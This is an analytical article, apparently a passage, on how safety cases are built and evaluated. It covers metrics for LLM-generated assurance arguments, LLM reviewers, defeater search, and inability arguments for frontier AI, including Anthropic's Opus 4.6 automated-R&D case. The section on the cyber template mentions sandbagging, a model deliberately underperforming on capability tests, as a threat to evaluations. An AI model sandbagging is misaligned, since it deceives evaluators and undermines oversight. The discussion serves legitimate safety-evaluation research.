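Semantic similarity rose with the extra information for every system, so the measure does respond to content. But the researchers took that information from the same papers as the reference arguments. In a real project, somebody would have to find the relevant facts among thousands of pages and might miss some.

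Exact match also depended heavily on which case served as the worked example. When the researchers replaced the DeepMind example with any of the other three available, GPT-4o's exact match for BlueROV2 fell from 0.65 to about 0.2. Its semantic similarity stayed between 0.86 and 0.89, so the meaning apparently changed very little even though the wording changed a great deal.

### The price of leaving out a claim

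A small calculation shows how little an omission can cost. Suppose the reference is a crossing argument with 11 elements, in this order:

1. The crossing control system is safe
2. Argument by claiming safety of all safety-related functions
3. Functions are train detection, road warning and obstacle detection
4. Train detection is safe
5. Train detection test report
6. Road warning is safe
7. Road warning test report
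8. Obstacle detection is safe
9. Obstacle detection test report
10. Interactions between system functions are non-hazardous
11. Interaction analysis report

One model copies only the first nine of the 11 elements, so its argument has no interaction claim. Another includes all 11 but writes "is acceptably safe" wherever the reference has "is safe". A safety engineer would reject the first argument but hardly notice the different wording in the second.

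Exact match can be calculated as the share of elements reproduced word for word. The faulty argument then scores 9/11, or 0.82, while the complete one scores 7/11, or 0.64, because the extra word changes four goals.

BLEU is

BP × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4),

where *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for being too short. If the reference has *r* words and the new text has *c*, then BP = exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is smaller than *r*, and 1 otherwise. The faulty argument has 47 of the reference's 56 words, and every sequence in it also occurs in the reference, so its score is exp(1 − 56/47), or 0.83. The complete argument escapes the length penalty but loses marks for every sequence that contains "acceptably".

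Semantic similarity needs a language model to calculate, but a crude substitute is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' word counts:

| Argument | Exact match | BLEU | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction claim or report | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Complete, with "acceptably safe" | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The dangerous argument scores higher than the harmless one on all three measures, though only slightly on BLEU. Its BLEU score is also above the highest median in the study, 0.81.

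Exact match penalizes the same omission less in a larger safety case. If a model omits *k* of *N* elements and copies the rest, it scores (*N* − *k*)/*N*. Leaving out a claim and its evidence gives 0.92 for a case with 24 elements and 0.996 for one with 500. The score weights all elements equally, but the conclusion of a safety case can depend on a single one. A more suitable test would list the claims that the conclusion needs and fail any argument that lacks one.

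### One branch instead of three

The BlueROV2 results include a real omission of this kind. The robot's pattern allows "one or more" copies of each of two goals and "zero or more" copies of an assumption. The published argument has 24 elements, including three copies of one goal, one of the other goal and three of the assumption.

GPT-4 Turbo produced only one copy of each repeatable part of the pattern, for a total of 18 elements. This left out two of the three branches under one strategy. A check for structural conformance could not detect the omission, because the pattern requires only one copy.

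GPT-4o produced three copies of each and 42 elements altogether. Some of the extra elements supported two goals that the human authors had left undeveloped. Odu and colleagues thought GPT-4o had followed the reference more closely, which is true of the number of branches. But an undeveloped goal openly marks where the argument stops. Unless the system information contained the missing support, GPT-4o had made it up, and a reader could no longer tell that the work was unfinished.

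In that condition, GPT-4 Turbo's median scores were higher than GPT-4o's on all three measures, including 0.76 against 0.65 for exact match. The two diagrams come from single runs and the medians from five, so the omission may not be typical, but the scores did not reveal it.

The researchers attributed most of the low scores for the pump and the messaging server to the same ambiguity about the number of branches, which also led the models to generate duplicate goals. The models also sometimes left pattern symbols in the finished argument. The researchers planned to add more precise rules about multiplicity, but these would help only if someone supplied the right number, as with the crossing's list of functions.

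Two of the researchers also rated 40 of the arguments by hand for "reasonability", from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, and the raters agreed fairly well. They defined a reasonable element as one that could have been in the reference but was not. This definition gives a model fair credit for sensible additions, but it directs raters to what the model wrote rather than what it left out. Odu and colleagues concluded that models could produce first drafts for experts to refine.

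### A safety case for Baidu Apollo

A reference argument can have gaps, and a model then loses marks for filling them. This problem is clearest in a later study, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, by Odu, Belle and Wang. Apollo is an open-source system for driverless cars, and the study covers the component that predicts where other vehicles and pedestrians will go. The researchers wrote a safety case for this component by hand, then had a language model recreate it from the 16 documents and other items they had produced while doing so. They concluded that combining human expertise with a model was a promising way to write safety cases.

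They built the reference from public sources, without access to driving or simulation data. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, but left out three of its six stages, which cover the training data, the learning process and the verification of the trained model. The reference therefore lacks evidence a regulator would surely want before allowing the car on the road.

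Their hazard analysis is also narrow. They listed five functions and applied one guide word, "wrongly", to each, which gave malfunctions such as "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". Engineers usually try other guide words, such as "late" and "not at all". The list therefore omits a correct prediction that arrives after the car has reached the junction. A model that reproduced this safety case perfectly would also omit late predictions, and adding them would make its output less similar to the reference.

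### Language models as reviewers

If comparing texts does not reveal omissions, a model might find them by reading the argument as a reviewer would. *LLMs as Judges*, a November 2025 study by an overlapping group of researchers, tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers wrote a separate set of instructions for each of the four stages of Kelly's review procedure. At each stage, the model had to rate the argument from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), name each faulty element, explain the fault and suggest a repair.

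The models reviewed four published cases, which were the infusion pump, the messaging server, the Apollo component and a system that keeps a car in its lane. The researchers tried a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and one that added an example of a human review. They ran each combination five times and collected 960 reviews.

On average, the models rated the arguments between 2.5 and 3.75, but they showed little agreement beyond chance on individual arguments. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Nine of the 12 values were below zero and the highest was 0.15. The measure is strict here because it counts a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement. Even so, someone who relied on one model's rating of a particular argument could not expect another model to confirm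 it.

The comparison with people was weak. The researchers had no list of faults that experts had found in these cases, so they could not calculate what share the models caught. Instead, two of them agreed on guidelines, and one then scored all the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. A confident, detailed review can score well even if it misses the most serious problem. On this scale, where 1 is best, DeepSeek-R1 with the example review averaged 1.1 for informativeness when criticising arguments, but only 3 for usefulness.

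None of the four models consistently found undeveloped goals, which are goals with no support, and sometimes they missed every one. The pump's safety case contains the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" with nothing beneath it. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it too, but also reported missing support for a neighbouring goal about underinfusion, which had plenty. Both goals had the label G3, and the researchers think the duplicate label caused the error.

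Ordinary software could have done this part without mistakes. AdvoCATE can list every goal that does not lead to evidence, and a simple program can find duplicate labels. With step-by-step instructions, all four models were more useful for checking well-formedness, where such programs already work well, than for criticising the argument, where reviewers most need help. It would make sense to leave these checks to conventional software and have the model look for problems of meaning, such as a test plan in place of a test result.

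DeepSeek-R1 did produce one criticism of that sort, which was that the operational testing logs in the Apollo case might not cover both of the goals they support, one about design and one about operation. It could not check this because the models had only the text of the argument, not the documents it cited. The models' criticisms were often about these missing documents, and this lowered their scores for usefulness. Human reviewers with the same material could not have audited the evidence either.

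The 2025 models in this study are also out of date, and newer ones may well find every undeveloped goal. But that would not show how many missing *claims* they find. To measure that, researchers could remove a necessary claim from a sound argument, redraw the diagram so that no goal looks undeveloped, and count how often reviewers notice the omission.

### NASA's objections

Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, asked in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They found 14 works that proposed using language models to write arguments, translate parts of them into formal logic or generate defeaters (stated reasons to doubt an argument). Eight included some test of the proposal.

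Some tests were quizzes about notation, with questions such as how many kinds of element a GSN diagram has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them does not show that a model can argue that an aircraft is safe. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman objected that the examples predated the models' training cut-offs, so a model might be repeating its training data. They also doubted that small examples from academic papers were worth reproducing, since these leave out much of what real certification involves. They found no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field.

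These objections closely fit the experiments with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. For instance, the Toronto researchers used the messaging server's published argument as ground truth, although it leaves some goals unsupported for lack of space.

Graydon and Lehman also raised an objection that better models would not remove. People who propose these tools usually assume that an expert will check the output, but checking a fluent draft is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do such checking. An engineer who writes the crossing's interaction claim by hand has to consider whether the barriers come down before the train arrives, while one who is given the claim may only check that it is there. Graydon and Lehman called thinking "the hard part" of the work and doubted that automating the typing would save much money.

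Researchers usually compare a model with an unaided person. A fairer comparison would give that person a set of patterns or a checklist of common defeaters, as a company could. If a checklist helps the person find as many omissions as the model does, it is probably the better choice because it is cheap and easy to inspect.

Later work answers only part of this. *LLMs as Judges* cites the NASA critique as a call for further research, but Graydon and Lehman gave a stronger warning that these tools might make systems less safe. The researchers included the recent Apollo case to reduce the chance that models had seen it in training. They did not compare the models with human reviewers, nor did they compare people working with and without a model's help. They also cite Diemert and colleagues, who proposed a way to weigh the risks and benefits of each use and urged the field to agree on evaluation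 standards.

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (August 2026) applied the idea in an industrial setting, compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant ones before it writes. Odu and colleagues had suggested this as a next step. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a framework for medical devices that also grounds a model's output in evidence.

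Retrieval should reduce invented evidence, because a reviewer can open the document behind each statement. It is less likely to help with omissions. If nobody has analysed how the crossing's functions interact, there is no report to retrieve, and the search may return the test plan as the closest match. The model would then have to reject every document as inadequate and leave the goal undeveloped, which GPT-4o did not do with BlueROV2.

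Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk prepared with Rushby, argued that people are not very good at this work either, as the low overlap between reviewers A and B suggests. He thought that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but that in future they might have to justify *not* using it. He also distinguished people who produce a good safety case despite the struggle from people who produce one because the struggle makes them understand the system. A tool that spared the first group the effort would only help them. For the second group, a model that writes the argument could remove the step in which they would have noticed what was missing.

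## Searching real safety cases for defeaters

A program that looks for missing certificates, branches or subclaims needs a list or formula to compare the argument with. A reviewer can also start from a claim and think of reasons it might be wrong. These reasons are called defeaters, and they can cast doubt on a claim, a reasoning step or an item of evidence. Defeaters need not appear in any pattern, so searching for them can find gaps that the pattern's author never considered.

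*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which a reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of an argument diagram. The doubt can begin as a vague feeling that something is missing. The team investigates it and either dismisses it or turns it into a specific counterclaim with its own supporting argument. A related method, eliminative argumentation, builds the whole case by finding reasons why the top claim could be false and removing them one by one.

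### Three doubts about one argument

Suppose the engineers at the level crossing make this short argument:

- **Claim:** Obstacle detection senses every vehicle stuck between the barriers.
- **Reasoning step:** If the detector senses the vehicle in 1,000 varied trials, it will sense any stuck vehicle.
- **Evidence:** A report records 1,000 trials in which the detector sensed the vehicle.

A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false, such as "Unless snow covers the camera". The engineers reply that the camera has a heater, which kept the lens clear in winter tests. This refutes the doubt, but a reviewer can challenge the reply by pointing out that a power cut would stop the heater.

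An *undercutting* defeater is a doubt about the reasoning step: "Unless a vehicle beside a barrier is harder to sense than one in the middle of the road, where every trial took place". If so, the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the report were accurate. The engineers run more trials, and the detector misses a motorcycle beside the barrier. This sustains the doubt, so they have to change the detector or narrow the claim.

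An *undermining* defeater concerns the evidence. An example is "But the testers repeated every failed trial and reported only the passes". Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss a similar weakness in the claim that a system "passed N tests". They replace it with the claim that the system passed N successive tests and had no other failures, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count.

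If nobody has asked the testers, the last doubt stays open. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe then treats the evidence as contested and every claim above it, including the top claim, as unsupported. If the engineers judge the doubt minor and explain why, they can instead accept it as a residual risk. The software then counts the doubt as false, so the top claim can succeed without anyone asking the testers. A reviewer should therefore read the accepted risks as carefully as the argument.

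Some authors use these names differently, so stating clearly what a doubt is about matters more than its label. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues use the three kinds above in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, but Bloomfield and Rushby also call a doubt about insufficient evidence "undercutting".

### Seven categories of doubt

Engineers usually find defeaters through experience and imagination. To give them a checklist, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters that others had already written down. The team searched three databases, mainly for papers published from 2004 to 2024, and followed citations to find more. They excluded the many papers that contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their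 own arguments about small drones.

Two authors labelled each defeater independently, then compared their labels and merged those that overlapped, which left seven categories. The subtype numbers in the table below are counts of the entries in the paper's tables, and the examples are all about drones.

| Category | Subtypes | Example of a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | 18 | The wind is below the limit now, but there may be gusts |
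| Contextual | 5 | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission |
| Evidence validity | 4 | The tests of maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | 5 | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | 2 | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | 1 | Somebody jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | 3 | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

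The paper does not report how many defeaters fall into any category, so it gives no share for incomplete evidence. That share would depend heavily on what counts as incomplete evidence. The gusts are the example of "omission of key evidence", which this scheme classes as a logical fallacy, while the missing turbulence tests belong under evidence validity. Missing requirements have their own category, and incomplete data can also count as uncertainty.

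Nearly half of the 38 subtypes are logical fallacies that Gohar and colleagues took from Greenwell's group. The other categories are more useful for extending the search beyond logic to the people who operate the system or might attack it.

The taxonomy contains only published doubts from a handful of arguments, some by the same team. Gohar and colleagues warn that relying on existing literature may reinforce familiar kinds of doubt, and that fixed categories may limit a reviewer's creativity. The "unforeseen phenomenon" is a reminder that engineers can't foresee everything, but they can't investigate it until somebody suggests what it might be. Gohar and colleagues illustrated the categories on a flight authorisation system they were developing, and left trials with other users to future work.

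Several of the examples are also ordinary equipment failures, such as a battery that comes loose in flight. Graydon and Lehman noticed this in the wider literature and questioned whether searching for defeaters adds to conventional safety analysis or repeats it. The drone's hazard analysis should already include a loose battery. If it doesn't, the search has found a real gap, but a better hazard analysis might have found it with less effort. The turbulence example is a stronger reason for a separate search because it concerns the relation between a test and a claim, which an analysis of equipment failures might never cover.

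### What a Defeater Card adds

A list entry such as "Unless the sensors disagree" gives a later reviewer little to work with. In June 2026, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, proposed a standard form for recording each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, including some on documenting AI systems and software requirements, and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. The author of a card records an identifier, type, version, date and status, and then answers six questions:

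- **What** part of the argument does the doubt affect, and how did somebody find it?
- **Why** does it matter, what does it assume, and how severe is it?
- **Who** raised it, and with what expertise or software?
- **When** does the problem occur, and how often?
- **Where** in the system and its surroundings does it apply?
- **How** will the team monitor or reduce it, how reliable is that remedy, and what risk remains?

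One of the published cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case claims that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft by combining radio signals, radar and camera images. When these sources disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists late manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and attributes the problem to an assumption that sensor noise is the same everywhere. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Some airframes cannot use this remedy, and the card's status is "Open".

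The form lets a reviewer compare the cause with the remedy, and here they don't fully match. The card lists partial cloud and radar clutter as causes along with glare, but turning the camera away from the sun helps only with glare. The card also gives the affected claim a different number and slightly different wording from the paper's text, which could cause errors in a program that follows identifiers. Gohar and colleagues discuss neither mismatch. A fully completed card gives a reviewer more to check, but its contents can still be wrong.

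Cards also record why engineers dismissed a doubt. If the crossing engineers dismissed the snow problem because of the heater, a later team that removes the heater to save power would know to reopen that doubt. A plain list with "snow" crossed out would not show the connection to the heater.

Gohar and colleagues tested the format on two cases, the drone and a molecular circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. They report that using the format made them think harder about how a failure would happen. Several defeaters in the literature had amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". But they did not run a user study, so nobody knows whether teams with cards find more gaps than teams with a list, or whether the benefit is worth the time. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents trivial doubts thoroughly and leaves out the serious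 ones.

### Doubts from a language model

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) argues for using language models to suggest defeaters because they can produce doubts quickly, and a false doubt seems less dangerous than a false reassurance. An engineer reviews each suggestion as a question, so a mistake leads to too much caution.

Viger's group used GPT-4, now long out of date, to generate 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Three reviewers assessed the defeaters. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases.

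| Result | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Suggestions that were concrete about what was wrong, where and why | 52% |
| Suggestions that practitioners added to their safety cases | 32% |
| Suggestions too irrelevant or incoherent to repair | 5% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only people found | 23% |
| Defeaters in the user study that only the model found | 30% |

If the last two rows are shares of all the defeaters in the user study, people and the model both found the remaining 47%. The practitioners left out about two-thirds of the suggestions. Some of those may have been duplicates or too minor to include, rather than wrong, but Viger gives no separate figure for redundant suggestions.

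Few suggestions were nonsense, but most took time to review without changing the safety case. At ten minutes each, 171 suggestions would take more than 28 hours. Engineers might also rely on the model's list instead of doing their own search, and would then miss the defeaters that only people found. Practitioners found the suggestions especially useful as a check after a first pass, and doing that pass first reduces this risk.

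Other early experiments compared a model's defeaters with ones that people had published. In one that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model received 58 propositions from the collider's safety case and completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. Their objection that a model may be repeating its training data applies here too. Other researchers complained that a model had not produced the "right number" of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman asked what that number would be.

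Shahandashti and colleagues found that similarity to published defeaters was a poor guide to quality. They gave GPT-4 Turbo nine fragments of safety cases under four conditions. Given neither an example nor information about the system, it produced defeaters with the highest average text similarity to the published ones, 0.57 out of 1. But two human raters gave these defeaters the worst average score for reasonability, 4.72 on a scale where 5 is unreasonable. Adding one example barely changed the similarity, to 0.56, but improved the reasonability score to 2.94.

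### Grading the suggestions automatically

If a model can produce hundreds of doubts, a program that discarded the poor ones would save a lot of work. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) built such a program using the GPT-4 suggestions for the car and the collider. Two people had already scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each suggestion from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific).

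The two reviewers often disagreed. For the "why" of the cruise-control suggestions, they gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases (56%), while chance would produce about 57% agreement. Across both systems and all three parts, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

Rohlinger and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each suggestion into 768 numbers. They added measures of how closely the suggestion resembled the relevant part of the safety case, and trained simple classifiers to predict the "what" and "why" scores. They trained the classifiers mainly on suggestions the reviewers agreed on and tested them mainly on suggestions the reviewers disagreed on. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and an improvement in agreement of about 40%.

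Neither result shows that the program can recognise a good defeater. The classifier that scored 0.84 scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately, so the 0.84 apparently counts a prediction as correct if it matches *either* reviewer. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, both answers count as correct. The classifier gave a 2 in 169 of 184 test ratings. Based on the published score counts and kappas, always answering 2 would have matched at least one reviewer in 171 of the 184, or 93%.

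The improvement in agreement has a similar problem, because Rohlinger and colleagues measured it on suggestions selected largely because the reviewers disagreed. They compared the program's agreement with each reviewer against the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was bound to be low on these suggestions, with one kappa as low as −0.50. The program's own kappas for "what" and "why" ranged from −0.09 to 0.34, which is still weak.

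Even an accurate grader of this kind would measure how clearly someone expressed a doubt, not how much it mattered. One suggestion warned that the collider relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses. The reviewers gave it 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why". To decide whether the warning is serious, an engineer has to find out what happens in the collider when that system fails.

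### When to stop looking

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished search is indefeasibility. The team must have dealt with every doubt it identified, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. Minor doubts can remain if the team has examined and accepted them.

A reviewer can check whether a team has dealt with the doubts it recorded, but the record doesn't show doubts that nobody found. For example, the software described by Bloomfield and colleagues treats every reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. The designers preferred this to a tick box because a defeater records *why* a step is unsound. But a step that an expert examined and found sound can then look the same as one that nobody read. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* acknowledges that eliminative argumentation cannot guarantee that engineers will find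 every relevant defeater.

Indefeasibility therefore makes more sense as an aim than as a test that a team can pass. What a team can show is that it searched well, by recording who looked, where they looked and what they found. Reviewers have several ways to organise and limit that search:

- They can go through the argument step by step and challenge anything that keeps a step from being deductive. This limits the number of places to look, though not the number of doubts at each place.
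- A separate team can build a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. It needs only one strong defeater to succeed, but a team working entirely independently may raise many irrelevant ones.
- They can match the effort to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby would let less critical systems treat minor doubts as settled more easily.
- They can hold workshops with people from different backgrounds, as the project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) did.

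Gohar and colleagues found that some organisations do a single round of defeater analysis, while others repeat it and focus on the riskiest areas.

When a team cannot show that its list of doubts is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest including a visible reminder that there may be others. In one example, they list two doubts about experts' probability estimates, whether they are valid and whether they are repeatable, and add a third entry called "other doubts". This entry prevents the argument from implying that there are no other doubts, but it does not help anyone find them.

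The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed, as with reviewers A and B. On the reading of Viger's figures above, people found 70% of the known defeaters and the model found 77%, with 47% found by both. People found 47 of every 77 that the model found, or 61%. If they also found 61% of *all* the defeaters, there would be about 115 for every 100 known, leaving 15 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because people and the model may tend to miss the same defeaters. For example, both could easily miss snow if nothing in the crossing's documents mentions it.

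A team might be justified in stopping when the estimate is low, but not just because it has answered many doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby think confidence should depend on both the number and the severity of the defeaters a team has eliminated. If only the number counted, a team could raise confidence by refuting fifty trivial doubts, a practice Gohar and colleagues warn about as defeater hacking.

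*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and recommends a quick route for investigating doubts that arise after deployment. If a driver reports that the barriers at the crossing stayed down on a stuck car in the first heavy snow, that is a new defeater, and the engineers should reopen the claim even if they closed the safety case months ago.

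## An argument that an AI model cannot automate research

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Similarly, a garden railway needs no barriers because its trains are too light and slow to hurt anyone.

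The argument does not rely on safeguards, so it no longer holds once a system is capable enough to automate research. The developer then has to show that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system would behave well even though it could cause the harm.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, argued in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development (R&D), and that the risk of a catastrophe by that route was therefore very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, responded in May with its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

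### From a harm to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out the steps of an inability argument about cyberattacks. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers already relied on it, often without saying so. They used Claims Arguments Evidence, a simpler notation than GSN. As in Assurance 2.0, an author can attach a side-claim to a reasoning step.

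The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to test scores:

1. The author describes ways in which the model could contribute to harm. Each of these "risk models" combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
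2. The author chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can mark these, because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.
3. The author decides how to run the tests. The model might work alone, work under a human supervisor, or assist volunteers who play the attacker.
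4. Evaluators run the tests. The lowest claim might be that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on the tasks about finding weaknesses.

A low score supports the top claim only if the author also supplies what connects them:

| Link | What an instance must supply | A difficulty that Goemans and colleagues note |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to risk models | A list that includes at least the easiest ways to cause harm, and a justification for the selection | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
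| Risk models to proxy tasks | Tasks that predict success in a real attack, and pass marks that reflect what people at each skill level can do | Evaluators have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly |
| Proxy tasks to test conditions | Conditions that cover the ways an attacker might use the model | Volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation |
| Test conditions to results | The scores, a check for errors, and evidence that the evaluators got the best performance the model could give | A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators |

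To get a model's best performance, evaluators try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on similar tasks until more effort brings little improvement. A score can be too low because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

The advice to test the easiest risk models is based on the idea that an AI model that cannot carry them out is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This holds only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model. A model might fail at a simple but tedious attack and still write an exploit that few human experts could.

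Goemans and colleagues assume some of the side-claims without giving evidence for them. One is that the choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that matter. Another is that weak effort by the evaluators and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. An author who follows the template can also leave these as assumptions, so a structural check would accept an instance that gave no reason to believe either. Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept and describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases.

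### Attacks that nobody has foreseen

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so Goemans and colleagues reasonably treat the division's completeness as a matter of logic. But the claim about novel attacks then has to cover attacks nobody has thought of, and evaluators cannot write tests for attacks nobody has thought of.

The template supports that claim with three items of evidence: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. In their view, this misses a core part of what a safety case is for.

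As a complaint about notation, the objection is debatable. In GSN, too, an item of evidence may sit directly under a claim. The objection is stronger as a point about content, because the evidence concerns what the developer would do after a novel attack, while the claim concerns the risk that the model poses. An author who wrote out the missing argument would need subclaims such as these:

- Monitoring would reveal a novel attack before it did unacceptable harm.
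- The developer would then withdraw the model.
- Withdrawing the model would stop the harm.

A reviewer could challenge any of these claims. Goemans and colleagues record two of the challenges as defeaters: harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They also point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline, because other people have copies. The template therefore includes the doubts but omits the claims they challenge. This branch also isn't really an inability argument, because it doesn't show that the model could not carry out a novel attack.

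Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more broadly because developers test a finished model, find no problem and argue that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their safety argument depends on decisions they made throughout the design. This criticism applies especially to an inability argument, which may consist only of tests on a finished model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to developers discovering a model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them in advance. The argument therefore has to rely more on tests than it would for an engine. This answers only part of the objection, because a developer can still decide before training to leave out dangerous material. Feakins and colleagues mention changes to training as a way of limiting knowledge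 of chemical and biological weapons.

Lee and colleagues also offer four patterns for AI systems and a library of templates with a classification of claims, arguments and evidence. The patterns cover capabilities that emerge during testing, comparisons of risk where no correct answers exist, models that keep changing, and decisions to accept a risk below some threshold. Their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't show how well the patterns work for a dangerous capability.

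A survey of a company's researchers would presumably count as "expert-driven" evidence in this classification. A reviewer would learn the type of evidence from this label, but not whether the survey's questions could support the claim, which was the main difficulty with Anthropic's case.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic is concerned that AI could take over most of the work of advancing a field such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Progress might then be fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries. Models with dangerous goals could also use the new technology against people. Anthropic considered effects on this scale at least plausible once AI can automate nearly all the work people do to advance research in such fields.

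The argument that Opus 4.6 did not pose this risk is short. Anthropic believed the model was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields, and considered this enough to treat the risk as low. It used AI research as its "early proxy" for the other fields because it understood AI research best. Its overall assessment was "very low".

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
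|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering | 21.24 of 45 solved on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | 0.613, against a "rule-out" threshold of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No participant believed that the model met the threshold |
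| Comparison of the pace of improvement over time | Roughly steady exponential progress, with low confidence |

A score below 0.6 on the research projects would have helped to show that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above 0.6, so this test no longer supported the argument. The score does not show that the model was equivalent to a researcher, particularly since the tests' designer set the threshold by judgement. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of the tests, so the case rested mainly on the survey, as METR observed.

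Anthropic did not present this section as an instance of the cyber template or of any other pattern. The table below is therefore an interpretation of how the case fits the inability form:

| Step in the inability form | Anthropic's case | Support for moving from the step above |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A catastrophe caused by automated research in any field | |
| Capability needed for the harm | Fully automating the research | None. Anthropic does not argue that partial automation is safe |
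| Field that stands in for the others | AI research | The phrase "early proxy", with no argument |
| Task that stands in for the capability | Doing the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | A model that cannot do this job cannot do everyone's |
| Results | The survey and the tests | Anthropic's summary of the answers and scores |

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

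Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result would not support a very small chance over a substantial one on I. J. Good's measure of evidence. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

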